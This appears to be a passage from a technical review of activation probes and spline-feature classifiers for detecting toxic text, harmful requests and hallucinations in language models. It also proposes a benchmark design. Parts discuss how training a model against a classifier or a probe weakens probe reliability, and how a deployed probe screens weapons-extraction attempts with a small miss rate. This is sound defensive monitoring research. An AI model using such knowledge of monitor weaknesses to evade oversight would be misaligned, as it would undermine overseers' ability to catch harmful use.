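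Wehner and Fritz tested whether probes still work after being used to train the model, so their scores come from fine-tuned models. After ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, without a probe, probes trained beforehand on separate data scored 0.957 and newly trained ones scored 0.958. After they trained the model to prefer replies that the text classifier rated less toxic, new probes scored only 0.770. New probes scored 0.926 when one probe rated the replies instead, and 0.992 when ten probes did.

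Much of the spread in these scores may be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. The models trained on preferences gave toxic replies to only 11% to 15% of 100 test prompts. If the probe scores were computed from the same replies, each depends on about a dozen toxic examples. The study still suggests that a few hundred labels are enough for a useful toxicity probe, and that fine-tuning the model can make an existing probe less reliable. Spline features depend on the model's weights, so a spline classifier would also need to be rechecked after fine-tuning.

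An earlier detector, MULI (2024), trained a sparse logistic regression on the model's scores for possible first tokens of its reply, not on the residual stream. It used these scores because a model that is about to refuse gives high scores to different tokens. Probes on internal vectors have since become more common.

### Probes for harmful requests

Most of the recent probe studies test detection of harmful requests, not toxicity. The two overlap, but a polite request for bomb-making instructions is harmful and not toxic, and toxic text includes insults that contain no request. A good score on one task therefore does not guarantee a good score on the other.

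Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model. One probe simply takes the difference between the two classes' average vectors as its direction. Another adjusts that direction to maximise a smooth version of ROC-AUC. The study also ran four existing safety detectors on the same test prompts:

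| Detector | What it reads | ROC-AUC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | Text | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Text | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised probe, average of 12 models | Internal vectors | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of averages, average of 12 models | Internal vectors | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | Internal vectors | 0.959 | 57.6% |
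| ShieldGemma (9B) | Text | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The detectors differ much more in the last column than in ROC-AUC. ShieldGemma, a publicly available classifier, has a ROC-AUC of 0.94 but misses about 70% of harmful prompts at this threshold. Balestriero and colleagues report only ROC-AUC in their toxicity benchmark. Their best score, 0.9918, implies only that the detector catches at least 18% of toxic texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, by the limit derived in the background section. The actual figure is probably much higher, but ROC-AUC alone doesn't determine it.

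Llorente-Saguer also tested directions chosen without labels about harm, including a random one and the direction in which harmless prompts vary most. All had a ROC-AUC below 0.78 on every model and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at the strict threshold. The average gate vector $\bar{w}$ is also chosen without labels, but a spline classifier combines many such readings, so it could do considerably better than one direction at one layer.

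The choice of pooling changes the direction a probe learns. Llorente-Saguer compared directions from the last token with directions from each entry's maximum over all tokens. In the same layer of the same model, the two were about 73° apart, although both detected harm almost perfectly. A probe's direction therefore need not be the model's own representation of harm, just as $\bar{w}$ need not have a meaning of its own.

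The data preparation shows how easily probes can learn shortcuts. All the harmful training prompts ended with a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, a detector that used only this mark had a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Like the spline classifiers, a probe trained on a mixed collection such as Omni-Toxic could learn to recognise the source of a text instead of its toxicity, and it could probably do so at least as well as they could.

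### How well probes transfer to new data

With the punctuation removed, Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred well to two collections of harmful prompts that they had not seen in training. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.96 for distinguishing these prompts from ordinary instructions and about 0.98 for distinguishing them from harmless prompts written to look dangerous.

Other probes have done much worse. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each kind of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams or data theft. They trained each probe on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Residual stream probes had an average accuracy of 89% on test data from the same sources. Their accuracy fell to 60% on new harmful prompts and school mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the output of the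 attention layers reached 65%.

The 55 attention-output probes also learned nearly the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared size of their weight vectors. This is probably because every probe had to separate its kind of harm from the same sort of harmless instructions, so a general difference between the harmful and harmless collections was enough. When Shah and colleagues looked for the words in RealToxicityPrompts that the probes scored highest, the list for racial hate included "quantify", "within" and "better". To learn what distinguishes each type of toxicity, a probe would have to train against the other types as well as clean text.

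Transfer was also poor for hallucinations. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.12 between the directions from their three data sets. When they adapted the probe with 500 labelled examples from a new data set, the average ROC-AUC on Mistral-7B was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same data set. Spline features might transfer better, because a classifier with 224 inputs has fewer ways to fit the quirks of one data set, or worse, because the shares and distances depend so strongly on the kind of text.

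### Curved boundaries and running costs

Some detectors add flexibility to a probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the usual linear score with higher powers of learned projections:

$$\text{score} = c + v\cdot\bar{x} + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}\cdot\bar{x})^k .$$

The first two terms together form an ordinary linear probe. Training then adds one power at a time and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. A system can therefore compute the higher powers only for prompts where the linear part gives no clear answer. For vectors with 4,096 entries, each power adds about 262,000 weights.

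Oldfield and colleagues tested a polynomial probe on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training examples and includes many harmful prompts whose purpose is disguised. The largest accuracy gain over a linear probe was 10%, for certain categories of harm and certain models, and typical gains were smaller. For hallucinations, Lee and colleagues found that a small neural network changed the ROC-AUC by no more than 0.002. The polynomial probe starts from the average vector, so it cannot recover the differences between tokens that some spline features measure.

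Probes add almost no computation to running a model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096-entry vectors takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token. By the same calculation, an all-layer probe on Llama2-7B would take about 262,000.

The published spline code repeats the gate projection at every layer, which takes about 2.9 billion operations per token, or 11,008 times as many as the probe. An implementation that reuses the model's gate values would need a few operations for each of the 352,256 neurons, perhaps two million in total. Both methods would then add negligible computation to the forward pass, so speed is not a good reason to prefer spline features to a probe.

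Probes are also good enough for production use, at least for some tasks. The all-layer probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 conversations from people trying to extract dangerous weapons information. With its threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, it missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from a separate small language model, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens all conversations and passes about 5.5% of them to such a classifier.

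This probe scores every token and, during training, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. This design might suit the documents with one inserted ToxiGen statement, because a window can fall entirely within a 26-token statement, while an average over 1,024 tokens dilutes the statement's signal. The highest-scoring window would also help a moderator find the statement.

### A fair test

A direct comparison would need only one forward pass per text. A researcher could run Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on the texts, record the vectors that enter each MLP layer, and compute the inputs for all the detectors from these. The counts below are for Llama2-7B:

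| Input to the classifier | Numbers per text | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Seven spline features per layer | 224 | The method itself |
| Average projection on $\bar{w}$ at each layer | 32 | Whether the features do more than a fixed linear read-out |
| Average projections on seven random directions per layer | 224 | Whether the gate weights matter |
| Share of tokens that switch on each neuron | 352,256 | What is lost by averaging over neurons |
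| Average vector at one layer | 4,096 | An ordinary probe |
| Average vectors at all layers | 131,072 | A probe that needs no choice of layer |

Both the toxic and the clean training texts should be Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw data, so that a detector can't separate them by recognising the source. One test set should contain other comments from the same data, with duplicates removed. Others should come from sources that no detector saw in training, such as news-site comments or ToxiGen statements whose labels human raters have confirmed. All detectors must use the same splits.

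Every detector should leave out padding and the first token when pooling. Spline features include the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation over tokens, while an ordinary probe has only the average. To remove this advantage, the researcher could apply the trained probe to each token separately and give a second classifier the same four statistics of the resulting scores. Comparing this version with the ordinary probe would show how much the variation between tokens contributes to detection.

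Each detector should be trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled comments, with several random draws of each size. These totals must include any labels used to choose a layer or the penalty strength. All inputs need to be rescaled to a similar spread before training.

The results should include both ROC-AUC and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The second measure needs many clean texts. Llorente-Saguer's test had 750 harmless prompts, so 1% was only seven or eight of them, while 10,000 clean comments would allow 100 false positives. For the unseen sources, the researcher should keep the threshold chosen on Wikipedia comments and report how many clean texts it flags, since a moderator on a new website would have no labels for adjusting the threshold.

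The comparison with random directions matters most for the theory. If 224 random projections did as well as the spline features, the regions would be no more useful than an arbitrary summary of the same size. For practical use, the strongest evidence would be the spline features outperforming the penalised probe with 100 labels on unseen sources, where having few weights should help most.
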